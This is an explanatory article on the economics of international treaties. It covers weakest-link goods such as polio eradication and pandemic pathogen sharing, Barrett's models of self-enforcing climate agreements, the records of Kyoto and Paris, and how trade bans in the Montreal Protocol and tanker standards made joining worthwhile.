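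The polio eradication campaign has had a better-organised source of money than the smallpox campaign did. Rotary International, a network of service clubs, gives money and lobbies governments. By October 2026 it had put more than $3 billion into the effort, according to UA.News' *Pakistan records seven wild poliovirus cases since start of 2026* (2026). The campaign still had to cancel or postpone some activities in early 2003 for lack of money, and it then faced a $130 million funding gap for 2004–05.

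### Unable, unwilling or paid to be lax

A state that cannot do its part, like India before the smallpox campaign, needs money, equipment and trained people. Anomaly sees this as a reason for every country to care about the development and stability of all the others, since a failed state can undo what the rest have achieved. Barrett suggests that a world of stable states is itself a public good.

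More money does little when a government is able to act but objects to what others want it to do, unless its objection is the expense. In that case it may accept a payment, as in the example above. A government that distrusts the vaccinators may need to negotiate over who does the work and where. The WHO's polio staff have also publicly named countries and provinces that fell behind, which can work if the officials there care about their reputation abroad.

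Some states profit from doing little. Shipowners can register a vessel in a foreign country, and some countries, known as flags of convenience, attract them with low taxes and light regulation. A country that earns fees this way does not want to become stricter, and a state that attracted AI developers with lax rules would be in the same position. If laxity earned a country an extra 3 in the eradication game, it would get 8 by holding out and only 7 by joining the others. The others could pay it to change, but more countries might then become lax to get paid too. A better remedy is to take away the profit. Ports can inspect foreign ships and detain the unsafe ones, which makes a lax flag less attractive to shipowners.

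### When extra effort elsewhere helps

Anomaly objects that weakest-link goods are hard to find. The world can slow climate change without Monaco or Montenegro because neither emits enough to matter. Arce and Sandler count pest control and protection against computer viruses among "weaker-link" goods, where greater efforts elsewhere partly make up for the smallest effort. Disease control works this way too. Until the world eradicates polio, a country next to an endemic region can partly protect itself by vaccinating more of its own children.

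This makes a laggard less dangerous, but it can also bring back free riding. In one of Arce and Sandler's examples, two countries each contribute 0, 1 or 2 units, and each unit costs its contributor 2. The table shows each country's benefit before its own costs.

| Units from the two countries | Benefit to each |
|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 0 | 3 |
| 2 and 0 | 3.5 |
| 1 and 1 | 4 |
| 2 and 1 | 6.5 |
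| 2 and 2 | 8 |

If both countries contribute 2 units, each ends with 4. But either could then cut back to 1 unit and end with 4.5, so the arrangement doesn't last. In the only equilibria where neither country randomizes, one contributes a single unit and ends with 1, while the other contributes nothing and ends with 3. The game resembles chicken, because a single unit from one country gives the other much of what it wants. Under a strict weakest-link rule, that unit would be worthless by itself, and neither country could free ride on the other.

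### The Pandemic Agreement

When a new disease emerges, every country's safety depends on the country where it first appears. The disease is easiest to stop at the start, when few people have it, but other countries can begin work on tests and vaccines only if the affected country shares samples of the pathogen or its genetic sequence. That country may fear that foreign companies will use them to make vaccines its own people cannot get.

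The World Health Assembly adopted the WHO Pandemic Agreement in May 2025, but left this problem to an annex on pathogen access and benefit sharing. Under the annex, countries would quickly share dangerous pathogens and their genetic sequences in return for fair access to the resulting vaccines, tests and treatments. Countries must finish the annex before they can sign and ratify the agreement, according to Africa Global Village's *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations* (2026).

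WHO member states have been negotiating the pandemic annex on pathogen access and benefit sharing since July 2025. *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing* (Hindustan Times) reports that developed countries want users to have anonymous access to the sequences, which would make it hard to hold a company to any promise in return. The African countries have proposed that pathogen materials and data stay with the countries or regions that supply them. A manufacturer would have to accept their terms of access and sign a benefit-sharing contract with the WHO. Pakistan's delegate said, "Countries will share rapidly and confidently when they can see what comes back" (Cullinan 2026, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*).

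In November 2026 the WHO's members were still negotiating the Pandemic Agreement's PABS annex, which they now aim to put before the Assembly in May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026). If they succeed, the annex's promise of vaccines will give an unwilling country a reason to share what it finds, but will not by itself enable a country without good laboratories to detect a new pathogen.

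Even then, an outbreak could start in a country that has not ratified the agreement. The WHO's health regulations cover more countries. Their latest amendments, which include broader duties to report poliovirus, took effect in September 2025 for 182 of the 196 parties.

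## Goods that need the combined effort of many states

Slowing climate change takes the combined effort of many states. A tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect on the climate whichever country emits it, so extra cuts in one country can make up for missing cuts in another. One reluctant government therefore can't undo everyone else's work, as it can with polio. But no government can stop climate change by cutting only its own emissions, and each one pays the full cost of its cuts while the whole world shares the benefits.

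This is the same prisoners' dilemma as in the ten-country example. Barrett uses it to work out how many countries would join a treaty that no outside authority enforces. Such a treaty is self-enforcing if no member gains by leaving or breaking it and no outsider gains by joining.

### The conditions for a dilemma

In Barrett's 1998 model, each of *N* countries either pays or abstains. Paying costs a country *c*, and each payment is worth *d* to every country that pays and *b* to every country that abstains. When *z* countries pay, a country that pays therefore gets *dz* − *c*, and a country that abstains gets *bz*.

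Three conditions make this a prisoners' dilemma. Abstaining has to be the better choice however many others pay. If *z* other countries pay, a country gets *bz* by abstaining and *d*(*z* + 1) − *c* by paying, so the model requires

*bz* > *d*(*z* + 1) − *c*

for every *z* from 0 to *N* − 1. When nobody else pays, this reduces to *c* > *d*, which means that a country paying alone loses money. Both *b* and *d* also have to be positive, so that every country gains when another one pays. Finally, each extra payment has to raise the total payoff to the world, so that the best outcome is for every country to pay.

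If *d* exceeds *b*, contributing becomes more attractive as more countries do it, which economists call increasing returns. For most of the rest of this section, *b* equals *d*, so the simpler condition *b* < *c* < *Nb* applies again.

### How many countries a treaty can hold

Barrett adds a treaty to this game in three stages. First, each country decides whether to join. The members then decide together whether to contribute, choosing what maximizes their joint payoff. Finally, each non-member decides for itself whether to contribute. Barrett assumes for now that members always do what they agreed to do.

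Outsiders never pay, because a payment costs them *c* and returns only *b*. Members take one another's benefits into account. If all *k* members pay, each gets *bk* − *c*, and if none of them do, each gets nothing. They therefore pay only if

*bk* > *c*.

The treaty holds at the smallest whole number *k* that satisfies this condition.

In the original example, with ten countries, *c* = 1 and *b* = 0.3, a treaty among all ten would give each country a net gain of 2. But if one country left, the other nine would still gain by paying, since each would get 9 × 0.3 = 2.7 at a cost of 1. The country that left would get the same 2.7 without paying, so it would leave. The same reasoning applies to a treaty of nine, and so on down to a treaty of five, where a member gets 0.5 and could get 1.2 by leaving.

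Membership is stable at four. Each member gets 4 × 0.3 − 1, or 0.2. No member wants to leave, because the other three would together get only 0.9 from each payment of 1, so they would stop paying and the country that left would get nothing. An outsider gets 1.2 and would get only 0.5 as a fifth member, so no outsider wants to join. The four members gain 0.8 in total and the six outsiders gain 7.2, for a combined gain of 8, compared with 20 if all ten countries paid.

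The table repeats the calculation for smaller values of *b*.

| | *b* = 0.3 | *b* = 0.15 | *b* = 0.11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members of the stable treaty | 4 | 7 | 10 |
| Payoff to a member | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| Its payoff if it left | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Payoff to an outsider | 1.2 | 1.05 | no outsiders |
| Its payoff if it joined | 0.5 | 0.2 | no outsiders |
| Total gain to the world | 8 | 3.5 | 1 |
| Total gain if all ten paid | 20 | 5 | 1 |

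As *b* falls, the treaty grows until it includes every country, but there is less to gain from it. With *b* at 0.11, all ten countries join and together gain 1. With *b* at 0.3, six countries stay out and the world misses a gain of 12. Broad treaties of this kind hold mainly when they add little. A country stays in only if its leaving would make the others give up, and a large group gives up over one departure only if its members were barely gaining.

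Olson argued that only small groups would provide a public good voluntarily. Barrett's proof confirms this but shows that no fixed number counts as small. In one of his examples, a contribution costs the country making it 149 and is worth 1 to every country. A treaty can sustain 150 members, each of which spends 149 to get 150. In another, a contribution costs 4 and is worth 3 to every country, and a treaty can sustain only two members. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett 1994) had already reached a similar conclusion from two models. When many countries shared a resource in these models, treaties achieved little more than countries would have achieved without them.

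Cheaper technology can make the treaty smaller. Suppose *b* is 0.15 and the cost of paying falls from 1 to 0.4. Three countries are now enough to make paying worthwhile, so the treaty shrinks from seven members to three. The total gain falls slightly, from 3.5 to 3.3, even though the gain from full cooperation more than doubles, from 5 to 11. If the cost fell below 0.15, every country would pay out of self-interest and the dilemma would disappear.

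The model doesn't predict which countries will join. In the example with four members, an outsider gets six times as much as a member, so every country would rather be one of the six outsiders. Choosing whether to join is therefore a game of chicken. If countries announce their decisions one after another, the first six stay out and the last four have to join. The model also allows outcomes with no working treaty. If only one or two countries have joined, one more member would not make contributing worthwhile, so no country gains by being the next to join. Barrett avoids this problem by assuming that a country joins whenever joining doesn't make it worse off.

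Many treaties state how many countries must ratify before the treaty takes effect, and in the model such a clause could be set at *k*. Barrett notes that most treaties have more members than their clauses require. He takes this as a sign that the clauses usually help countries act together and do little to stop free riding.

The model also assumes that all countries are identical, which isn't true for climate change. The members of the G20, a group of large economies, produce about three quarters of global emissions, so the number of governments that matter most is closer to 20 than to 200. This helps, because a large economy gets more of the benefit of its own emissions cuts than a small one does. But it still gets only part of the benefit, and the other large economies gain from its cuts even if they make none.

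### Why repetition is not enough

The ten countries in the example choose only once, but real governments deal with one another year after year, so a country that abstains this year can lose the others' cooperation next year. Game theorists have proved, in results called folk theorems, that players who repeat a game indefinitely can sustain full cooperation if they care enough about the future, however many players there are.

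One strategy that does this is called Grim. Every country pays until one abstains, and then nobody pays again. In the ten-country example with *b* = 0.3, a country that abstains gains 0.7 once, because it gets 2.7 instead of 2. It then loses 2 in every later year, so a patient government would keep paying. Once the others have stopped, no single country has a reason to resume paying, because doing so alone would lose it 0.7 a year.

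Grim's punishment hurts the punishers as much as the country they are punishing. After a single lapse, all ten countries get nothing from then on, although they could agree to start again and each get 2 a year. Governments can always reopen a treaty, and a country that expects the others to forgive it has little to fear from Grim. Barrett therefore adds a second requirement. A single country must not gain by departing from the agreed strategy, and the countries as a group must also not gain by renegotiating when it is time to punish.

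A milder strategy, called Getting-Even, sometimes passes both tests. Under it, a country that fails to contribute one year must contribute the next year while the others abstain, after which everyone contributes again. Under the better-known tit-for-tat, each player copies the other's last move, so one lapse would leave two players taking turns punishing each other forever.

In the year of punishment, each of the other nine countries gets *b* from the offender's single payment. If they forgave the offender and all ten paid, each would get *dN* − *c*. They will carry out the punishment only if

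*b* ≥ *dN* − *c*, or equivalently *N* ≤ (*b* + *c*)/*d*.

When *b* and *d* are both 0.3, each of the nine other countries gets 0.3 from punishing and 2 from forgiving, so they forgive. With only four countries in the world, each of the other three would get 0.3 from punishing and 0.2 from forgiving, so they would punish. The limit is again four. When *b* equals *d*, the repeated game and the treaty game always give the same limit, because both require the other countries to prefer stopping to carrying on.

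Barrett shows that having fewer countries punish an offender doesn't help, though it might seem to reduce the burden of punishing. Countries that kept punishing while others abstained would be worse off than if everyone forgave the offender, so they would want to renegotiate. Payments among the punishers would not raise the limit either.

This result depends on which punishments are available. The countries in the model can punish only by withholding the public good, which hurts every country that benefits from it. *Collective Reciprocity and the Failure of Climate Change Mitigation Treaties* calls this collective reciprocity and contrasts it with club reciprocity, where members withhold something from the offender alone. For example, a country that breaks a trade agreement can lose access to its partners' markets while they keep trading with each other. Governments can also use this kind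 of penalty to support a public good, as they did with trade restrictions in the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer.

### Keeping promises and making them

States appear to comply with most treaties they join, even though few treaties contain serious penalties. In 1998 political scientists and lawyers disagreed about what this meant, and Barrett designed his treaty game partly to address the dispute.

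Chayes and Chayes argued in *The New Sovereignty* (1995) that the norm of keeping agreements explains most compliance with treaties. They observed that treaties rarely authorise sanctions and that governments rarely use those that exist. They thought sanctions would probably not work anyway.

In "Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?" (1996), Downs, Rocke and Barsoom replied that states mostly comply with treaties because most treaties require little of them. In their view, states avoid deep cooperation because they are unwilling or unable to enforce it. If a government promises only what it would have done anyway, its perfect compliance is no evidence that the treaty changed its behaviour.

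Barrett thinks that Chayes and Chayes looked at compliance without considering free riding by countries that never join a treaty, while Downs, Rocke and Barsoom treated noncompliance and this kind of free riding as the same problem. In the treaty game, Barrett accepts Chayes and Chayes' main claim by assuming that every member keeps its promises, but only four of the ten countries join.

Assuming perfect compliance makes no difference when *b* equals *d*. A member that cheats can do no worse to the others than stop contributing, which it would also do if it left. A penalty large enough to keep a country from leaving is therefore large enough to keep it from cheating. In Barrett's words, once a treaty has deterred free riding, "compliance enforcement comes free of charge." With increasing returns, the treaty game allows slightly more cooperation than the repeated game, but Barrett attributes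 this to the treaty game's simpler treatment of time.

Barrett's theory is also compatible with sanctions being rare, since a government that believes a threat of sanctions will avoid triggering them. This explains why governments seldom use sanctions, though it is a weaker explanation of why so few treaties mention them. He admits that his model can't settle who is right about compliance, but it does show that good compliance isn't evidence that a treaty has solved the free-rider problem.

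### When larger treaties can hold

Later economists have changed Barrett's assumptions about costs, or about what happens when negotiations fail, and built models in which large treaties hold and bring large gains.

Karp and Simon (2012), in *Participation Games and international environmental agreements*, looked at models in which countries choose whether to join a treaty and how much to cut emissions. They found that economists had nearly always assumed a convex marginal cost curve, meaning that each further cut costs more than the last and that this increase never slows down. If this holds, if every country would make some cuts anyway, and if each unit of cuts is worth the same, a stable treaty never has more than three members.

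Suppose each unit of cuts by any country is worth 1 to every country, and cutting *q* units costs a country *q*²/2. Acting alone, each of ten countries would cut 1 unit, for a total of 10. The stable treaty has three members that cut 3 units each, while the seven outsiders still cut 1 each, for a total of 16. Under full cooperation, each country would cut 10 units, for a total of 100.

Karp and Simon then relaxed the assumption so that marginal cost still rises, but the rise can slow down. They proved that a stable treaty can then have any number of members, depending on the exact costs. A country that joins a treaty has to cut more, but it gains if the other members respond by cutting more too, so joining is attractive if their response is large.

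A new technology can enable a treaty to achieve large cuts in emissions. Suppose a clean way of generating electricity allows deep cuts at a constant cost of 7.5 per unit, and each unit is again worth 1 to every country. Seven treaty members would not adopt it, because a unit of cuts is worth only 7 to them together, but eight members would. Each of the eight knows that the other seven would drop the technology if it left, so the treaty holds at eight members. If the technology allows 10 extra units of cuts in each country, the treaty achieves a gain of 200 out of the 250 that the world could gain from it.

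This weakens the link between broad treaties and small gains, because a small advantage on each unit adds up when there are many units. But the treaty still holds only if one departure would make the remaining members change what they do, as in Barrett's treaty of four. If the technology cost 2.5 per unit, three members would be enough to adopt it and the treaty would shrink to three, even though the world would have more to gain.

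Laboratory experiments that Karp and Simon cite found moderate support for the prediction that few join in the simplest version of the game. They also cite models in which modest treaties do better than treaties that try to capture every possible gain. The example in which cutting *q* units costs *q*²/2 shows how this can happen. If all ten countries agreed to cut 2 units each instead of 1, each would get 18, compared with 9.5 without a treaty. Everyone would prefer this to the stable treaty of three, which gives members 11.5 and outsiders 15.5. A country that left the modest treaty would gain only 0.5 if the others carried on, whereas it would gain more than 30 by leaving a treaty that required 10 units each. A small loss of reputation might be enough to hold the modest treaty together, but not the ambitious one.

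*A simple dynamic climate cooperation model* (Kováč and Schmidt, 2019) keeps Barrett's choice between contributing and abstaining but lets countries negotiate again after talks fail. In Barrett's treaty game, if one of ten countries refuses to join, the other nine sign without it. In the newer model, the nine can instead wait and negotiate again the next year, when they expect all ten to join.

With *b* at 0.3 and *c* at 1, a permanent treaty without the tenth country would give each of the other nine 1.7 a year. If they wait a year for the tenth to join, each gives up 1.7 this year to gain an extra 0.3 in every later year. They prefer to wait if they value a benefit next year at more than 85% of the same benefit now. The tenth country then has no reason to refuse, since it would only lose a year of cooperation before joining on the same terms. A treaty of all ten can therefore form at once,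 with the full gain of 20.

The tenth country gives in only because everyone expects it to. Kováč and Schmidt's main analysis assumes that a refusal this year doesn't change what countries expect next year. If the other nine came to believe the tenth would never join, they would have no reason to wait for it. The model also treats a signed treaty as permanent. Kováč and Schmidt argue that members would not want to leave if leaving only led to another delay and an invitation to the same countries to rejoin.

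Kováč and Schmidt also discuss a 2016 model by Battaglini and Harstad, in which large treaties hold under narrower conditions: countries choose how long the treaty lasts, and the treaty can't regulate their investment in clean technology. This creates a hold-up problem, in which a country invests too little because it fears that others will take advantage of the investment in the next round of talks. Kováč and Schmidt's own model requires neither condition, and they trace the difference partly to small details in how each model handles short-term agreements. They accept that such models are sensitive to these details and suggest that real negotiations may be too.

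### Kyoto

The Kyoto Protocol, negotiated in 1997, set binding emissions targets for industrialised countries and none for developing countries. Some delegates had suggested modelling it on the Montreal Protocol. Barrett, revising his paper a few months after the conference, wrote that the two agreements had much in common but that Kyoto lacked any mechanism to deter free riding.

Kyoto soon ran into the problem he had described. The United States and Canada were both able to avoid making the cuts without breaking a rule. The United States signed the protocol but never ratified it. Canada ratified it, fell far behind its target and announced in 2011 that it would withdraw.

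*Collective Reciprocity and the Failure of Climate Change Mitigation Treaties* estimates how the Kyoto Protocol, its Doha Amendment and the 2015 Paris Agreement affected emissions. The countries most willing to accept targets may be those whose emissions would have fallen anyway, so the study compares participants with an average of non-participants, weighted to match the participants' past emissions. It finds that the countries with commitments were mostly wealthy democracies that were likely to cut emissions on their own. After adjusting for this, it finds no statistically distinguishable effect of the treaties.

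The study applied the same method to the Kigali Amendment of 2016, which added hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), a group of powerful greenhouse gases, to the Montreal Protocol. Participation was similar to that in the Paris Agreement, but participants' HFC emissions fell sharply, so the method can evidently detect a large effect.

The study attributes the difference to the Montreal Protocol's ability to withhold benefits from outsiders. This is plausible, but the difference could also arise because industry can replace HFCs far more easily than economies can replace coal, oil and gas. The finding for Paris is also less secure than the one for Kyoto. Almost every country joined Paris, which leaves few suitable non-members to compare with members. If the treaty helped make clean technology cheaper, it would also have lowered emissions in non-members, and the comparison would miss that effect.

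### Paris

The Paris Agreement aims to keep warming well below 2°C above pre-industrial levels and to pursue efforts to limit it to 1.5°C. Each country chooses its own target. It must submit a pledge and take domestic measures to meet it, but has no legal duty to succeed. Barrett's theory predicts that a treaty without a way to deter free riding will either have few members with real obligations, as Kyoto did, or many with weak ones, as Paris does.

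The average pledge under Paris is more ambitious than the average target under Kyoto, according to the study of the three treaties. Governments may find larger pledges easier to justify when almost everyone is making one. But the pledges don't add up to the agreement's goals, as the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) reported in October 2026. Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), which reprints UNEP's summary, gives these cuts relative to 2025:

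| | By 2030 | By 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| If countries carry out their new pledges in full | 5–8% | 11–15% |
| To stay below 2°C | 11% | 24% |
| To return to 1.5°C by 2100 with the least overshoot | 18% | 45% |

The two lower rows are central estimates with wide ranges, and neither path is certain to succeed. The 1.5°C path has about an even chance of returning warming to that level by 2100. Under the pledges, emissions in 2035 would still be 6 billion tonnes above the 2°C path and 16 billion above the 1.5°C path, compared with total emissions of 58.4 billion tonnes in 2025. UNEP now considers warming above 1.5°C unavoidable, and according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026), warming would peak at 1.7–1.8°C around mid-century even on the most ambitious path it assessed.

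Many governments are also not on track to meet their pledges. UNEP projects 2.8°C of warming by 2100 under current policies, and 2.6°C if countries carry out their pledges and continue with similar efforts, according to Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026). Meeting every pledge and net-zero target would lower this to about 2.1°C.

A year earlier, UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025) had projected slightly less warming under the pledges, at 2.3–2.5°C, although it found that the new pledges had barely changed the projection. A co-author of the 2026 report blamed the worse outlook since then on upward revisions to past emissions and the formal withdrawal of the United States from the agreement, according to NDTV's *World On Track For 2.6 Degrees Celsius Warming This Century* (2026). US emissions also rose by 133 million tonnes in 2025, the largest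 increase of any country.

The gap between pledges and current policies appeared to narrow, but largely because the US withdrew and UNEP replaced its pledge with a projection based on American policy. Scripps News' *UN report calls out US emissions* (2026) reports that the US administration considers the international system unfair to Americans and is also trying to leave the UN's other climate work. The Paris Agreement has no penalty for leaving, and the remaining members did not give up when the US left. In Barrett's model, they would have given up if the treaty had been at its stable size.

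Over the past decade, 63 countries cut their emissions by a total of 1.8 billion tonnes, while 124 increased theirs by 7.2 billion. Free riding could explain these figures, but so could industries that would lose from the cuts persuading their own governments to delay. UNEP also found that many climate policies do reduce emissions and that solar and wind power have grown faster than even optimistic forecasts. Global emissions grew by 0.8% a year over the decade, about half the earlier rate. Cheaper clean energy may explain much of the slowdown, since it gives a country reason to cut emissions whatever the others do.

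In November 2026, governments met in Antalya, Turkey, for the UN's annual climate conference, COP31. Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) reports that they failed to agree on a proposed pact that lacked clear references to fossil fuels. Mail & Guardian's *COP31 collapses without climate deal as fossil fuel and finance divisions deepen* (2026) lists the European Union, Panama and the Marshall Islands among those that objected to the final text. *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision* (Chatterjee and Kung, 2026) puts most of the blame on the European Union and says many developing countries would have accepted the pact despite its weaknesses on finance. Governments also did not agree on what national pledges should contain, and postponed that question to the next session.

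## How a treaty can make joining worthwhile

Under Kyoto and Paris, a country that did little still received the full benefit of everyone else's cuts. Under some other treaties, a country does better by joining once enough others have joined. Barrett thinks negotiators should look for treaties of this kind, which turn the prisoners' dilemma into a coordination game. His 2016 paper, as summarised in slides from Ruhr University Bochum, argues that states are poor at contributing voluntarily and at enforcing agreements to contribute, but fairly good at coordinating. He accepts that such a treaty may fall short of the ideal, but thinks it nearly always beats the alternatives.

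Barrett's two main examples of success are the eradication of smallpox and the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer. Most countries already wanted to eliminate smallpox if the others did, but the ozone negotiators had to create that kind of incentive.

### The Montreal Protocol

Manufacturers once used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, air conditioners and many industrial processes. These chemicals destroy the ozone layer, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet radiation. In 1987, 24 countries negotiated the Montreal Protocol to limit them, according to *Accounting for unintended consequences of resource policy*. The first targets were modest. Developed countries had to cut CFC consumption to 20% below its 1986 level by 1994 and 50% below it by 1998, according to Centre for Public Impact's *The Montreal Protocol*. They also had to freeze their use of three halons,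 a related group of chemicals.

Targets alone would have left every country with a reason to stay out. They could also have caused leakage, a rise in emissions outside a treaty because its members have cut theirs. CFC factories could have moved to non-member countries and exported from there. If leakage is 40%, ten units of cuts by members lower the world total by only six.

The negotiators therefore banned members from trading CFCs, or products that used them, with non-members. This limited leakage and gave outsiders a reason to join. Each new member shrank the market in which outsiders could buy and sell, until the remaining countries had little choice but to join, according to Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*. Chemical companies could also invest in substitutes with more confidence, because they could expect demand for CFCs to fall.

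A version of Barrett's model shows how the ban works. In the ten-country example, a contribution costs 1 and gives every country 0.3. Suppose also that trade with each other country is worth 0.2, and that members and non-members stop trading with each other. If *z* other countries have joined, a country that joins gets

0.3(*z* + 1) − 1 − 0.2(9 − *z*),

because it gives up trade with the 9 − *z* outsiders. A country that stays out gets

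0.3*z* − 0.2*z*,

because it gives up trade with the *z* members.

| Other countries that have joined | Payoff from joining | Payoff from staying out |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2.5 | 0 |
| 3 | −1.0 | 0.3 |
| 6 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 7 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| 9 | 2.0 | 0.9 |

A country still prefers to stay out when six others are members, but it prefers to join when seven are. The tipping point is the membership level at which this preference switches. Above it, every remaining country wants to join, so all ten become members and achieve the full gain of 20. Without the trade ban, the stable treaty had four members and a gain of 8.

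If trade with each country is worth *g*, joining is the better choice when

*z* > (*N* − 1)/2 + (*c* − *b*)/2*g*.

The last term is positive in a prisoners' dilemma, so the tipping point is always more than half of the other countries. A country that thinks each of the others has an even chance of joining will therefore stay out. If trade is worth too little, there is no tipping point. In the example, there is one only if *g* is more than about 0.08.

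### Getting past the tipping point

A minimum participation clause solves the problem of who goes first. Suppose the treaty and its trade ban take effect only when seven countries have ratified. A country risks nothing by ratifying early, because it has no obligations until six others have ratified too. Once seven have ratified, the other three want to join.

The Montreal Protocol had such a clause, which required ratification by at least 11 countries that together accounted for two thirds of the world's 1986 consumption of the controlled chemicals. Counting consumption as well as countries made sense, because an outsider loses more when the members' market is large. Countries met the condition in time for the protocol to take effect on 1 January 1989.

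Poor countries had less to spend on replacing CFCs, and many expected to use more CFCs as they grew richer. The Montreal Protocol gave developing countries ten extra years to comply. In 1990 its members also created the Multilateral Fund, through which rich countries pay the extra cost of switching to substitutes. China and India joined only after the fund was created.

The trade ban reduced the payments needed. Suppose that contributing costs one of the ten countries 2.5 instead of 1, and that the other nine have joined. Without a trade ban, this country would get 2.7 by staying out and 0.5 by joining, so the others would have to pay it more than 2.2 to join. With the ban, it would get only 0.9 by staying out, so a payment of just over 0.4 would be enough. The other nine can afford this, since each gains 0.5 when it joins.

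*Who will win the ozone game?*, an early game-theoretic analysis of the treaty, gives a less optimistic assessment, arguing that the ten-year grace period made the agreement unstable and that developing countries could have bargained for larger payments. Even if the grace period did weaken the treaty, membership has grown to 198 parties (197 states and the European Union), according to the encyclopedia article *Montreal Protocol*. Members also tightened the original targets several times. Developed countries phased out CFCs by 1995 and the rest of the world by 2010.

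It is harder to say how much of this the trade ban achieved. *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2019) cites a study by Ulrich Wagner, which found that early ratifications caused other countries to ratify because of the trade restriction, as we would expect if there were a tipping point. But the payments began while membership was still growing, and industry found substitutes for CFCs at a tolerable cost. A trade ban might not have persuaded countries to give up something much harder to replace.

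Members also had their own reason to enforce the ban, which is rare for trade penalties. Suppose nine of the ten countries have joined. Enforcing the ban against the tenth costs each of them 0.2 in lost trade, so the tenth might doubt that they would enforce it. But suppose CFC factories would move to the tenth country if trade stayed open, undoing the equivalent of one member's contribution. Each member would then lose 0.3 by leaving trade open and only 0.2 by enforcing the ban, so all nine would prefer to enforce it.

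Barrett does not think climate negotiators could simply have copied the Montreal Protocol. In an interview with Gorecki (2019), he said they should have found another way to use countries' natural inclination to coordinate. He named the Kigali Amendment on HFCs as one climate agreement that does this.

### Tankers and ports

Oil tankers show how a standard can spread with even less enforcement. After unloading its oil, a tanker takes on seawater to stay stable. Older tankers carried this water in their empty cargo tanks and later pumped it out, along with the oil left inside. Governments first tried to limit how much oil ships could discharge, but they could rarely check what a ship did on the open sea. The MARPOL convention, negotiated in the 1970s, required large new tankers to have separate tanks for the water. An inspector in any port could see whether a ship had them.

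Suppose a shipping company trades with ten countries, and fitting its tankers with separate tanks costs 4. Each country that turns away tankers without them costs the company 1 in lost business. If only two countries do this, the company accepts the loss of 2 and leaves its tankers as they are. If five do, it fits the tanks to avoid losing 5. The tipping point is four countries, where the lost business equals the cost of the tanks. Each country that requires separate tanks gives shipowners everywhere another reason to fit them, and gives other governments a reason to register only ships that have them.

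A port that refuses a polluting tanker also protects its own coast. According to Barrett and Dannenberg, the standard spread because of this incentive and the advantage of owning ships that most ports will accept. MARPOL also had a minimum participation clause, under which it could take effect only when at least 15 states with half the world's merchant tonnage had joined.

Shipowners required to install separate ballast tanks lose space that could carry oil, and they might have found a cheaper way to keep oil out of the sea. An emissions limit lets them choose their own method, which a technology standard usually doesn't. So a government may have to choose between a cheap method that countries won't stick to and a more expensive one that they will.

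### Do people choose the easier game?

Barrett and Dannenberg (2017), in *Tipping Versus Cooperating to Supply a Public Good*, tested in the laboratory whether people make this choice well. Groups of five voted on whether to play a prisoners' dilemma or a tipping game, then played the winning game for five rounds. They did this four times. Everyone could see how the others had voted and what they had contributed.

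In the prisoners' dilemma, a player kept 5 by not contributing, and each contribution gave each of the five players 2. Each player got 10 if everyone contributed and 5 if nobody did, but a player could get 13 by being the only one not to contribute.

In the tipping game, only contributors benefited from the contributions. A player who held back got 5 whatever the others did. In the first version, a contributor got 2 for each contribution, including its own, so contributing was better than holding back if at least two others contributed. If all five contributed, each got 10, as in the prisoners' dilemma. The second version subtracted 2 from each contributor's payoff to represent the extra cost of a technology standard. Contributing was then better only if at least three others contributed, and each player got 8 if all five did.

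*Tipping versus Cooperating to Supply a Public Good* (Barrett and Dannenberg 2015), an earlier version of the paper, reports that all five members contributed in every group that chose the tipping game. All the groups soon chose that game when it could pay 10, but only about half did when it could pay 8. The other half stayed with the prisoners' dilemma and earned less.

The groups that stayed with the prisoners' dilemma had cooperated better in it than the groups that switched. Their partial success made them less likely to change games, and they believed they had chosen well. This is a plausible explanation for why governments might keep negotiating emissions limits that achieve a little, although a group of five students is a poor model of nearly 200 governments.

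The experiment also left out the hardest part of the problem, because free riders in its tipping game got no benefit from what others contributed. That assumption fits a technology that is useful only to those who adopt it. But a country benefits from a cooler climate whether or not it contributes, so a climate treaty would have to withhold some other benefit from free riders.

### A tariff on outsiders

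In *Climate Clubs* (2015), the economist William Nordhaus proposes an agreement whose members would each keep the price of emitting carbon dioxide above an agreed minimum, such as $25 a tonne, through a tax, tradable permits or both. Members would also limit other countries' access to their markets by putting a tariff on all imports from non-members.

Nordhaus began by estimating what countries would do on their own. In his simplest model, a country charges a carbon price equal to its share of the world economy times the global harm from a tonne of emissions. If a tonne does $40 of harm, a country with a tenth of the world economy charges $4. Given the actual sizes of countries, the average price would be about 12% of the efficient one. Treaties without penalties would raise it little, because few countries would join them.

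According to Niskanen Center's *Potential challenges to a climate club*, a tariff of only 3% would give outsiders a strong incentive to join a club with a carbon price of $25. A country that sold the club $100 billion of goods a year would face $3 billion in tariffs. Nordhaus calculated that fairly low tariffs could bring high participation with carbon prices of up to $50. But participation could also be partial, or no club might form, depending on the carbon price and tariff the founders chose.

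The tariff in this proposal applies to all goods, regardless of how much carbon went into making them. Nordhaus considered this simpler and more effective than taxing the carbon in each product, because the tariff is meant to make staying out expensive. It also costs the members' own consumers money. The Niskanen Center's analysis points out that import tariffs raise prices and make an economy less efficient.

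A club also faces a trade-off between ambition and size. Bourany (2024) finds that bringing in more countries requires a lower carbon tax, because some would rather pay the tariff than join if the tax is too high.

No group of countries has set up the club Nordhaus proposed. *International Climate Agreements*, a set of university lecture notes, finds only "soft clubs" such as the one the G7 founded, which has no binding penalties. The closest existing policy is the European Union's levy on the carbon emitted in making certain imports, which took full effect in January 2026.

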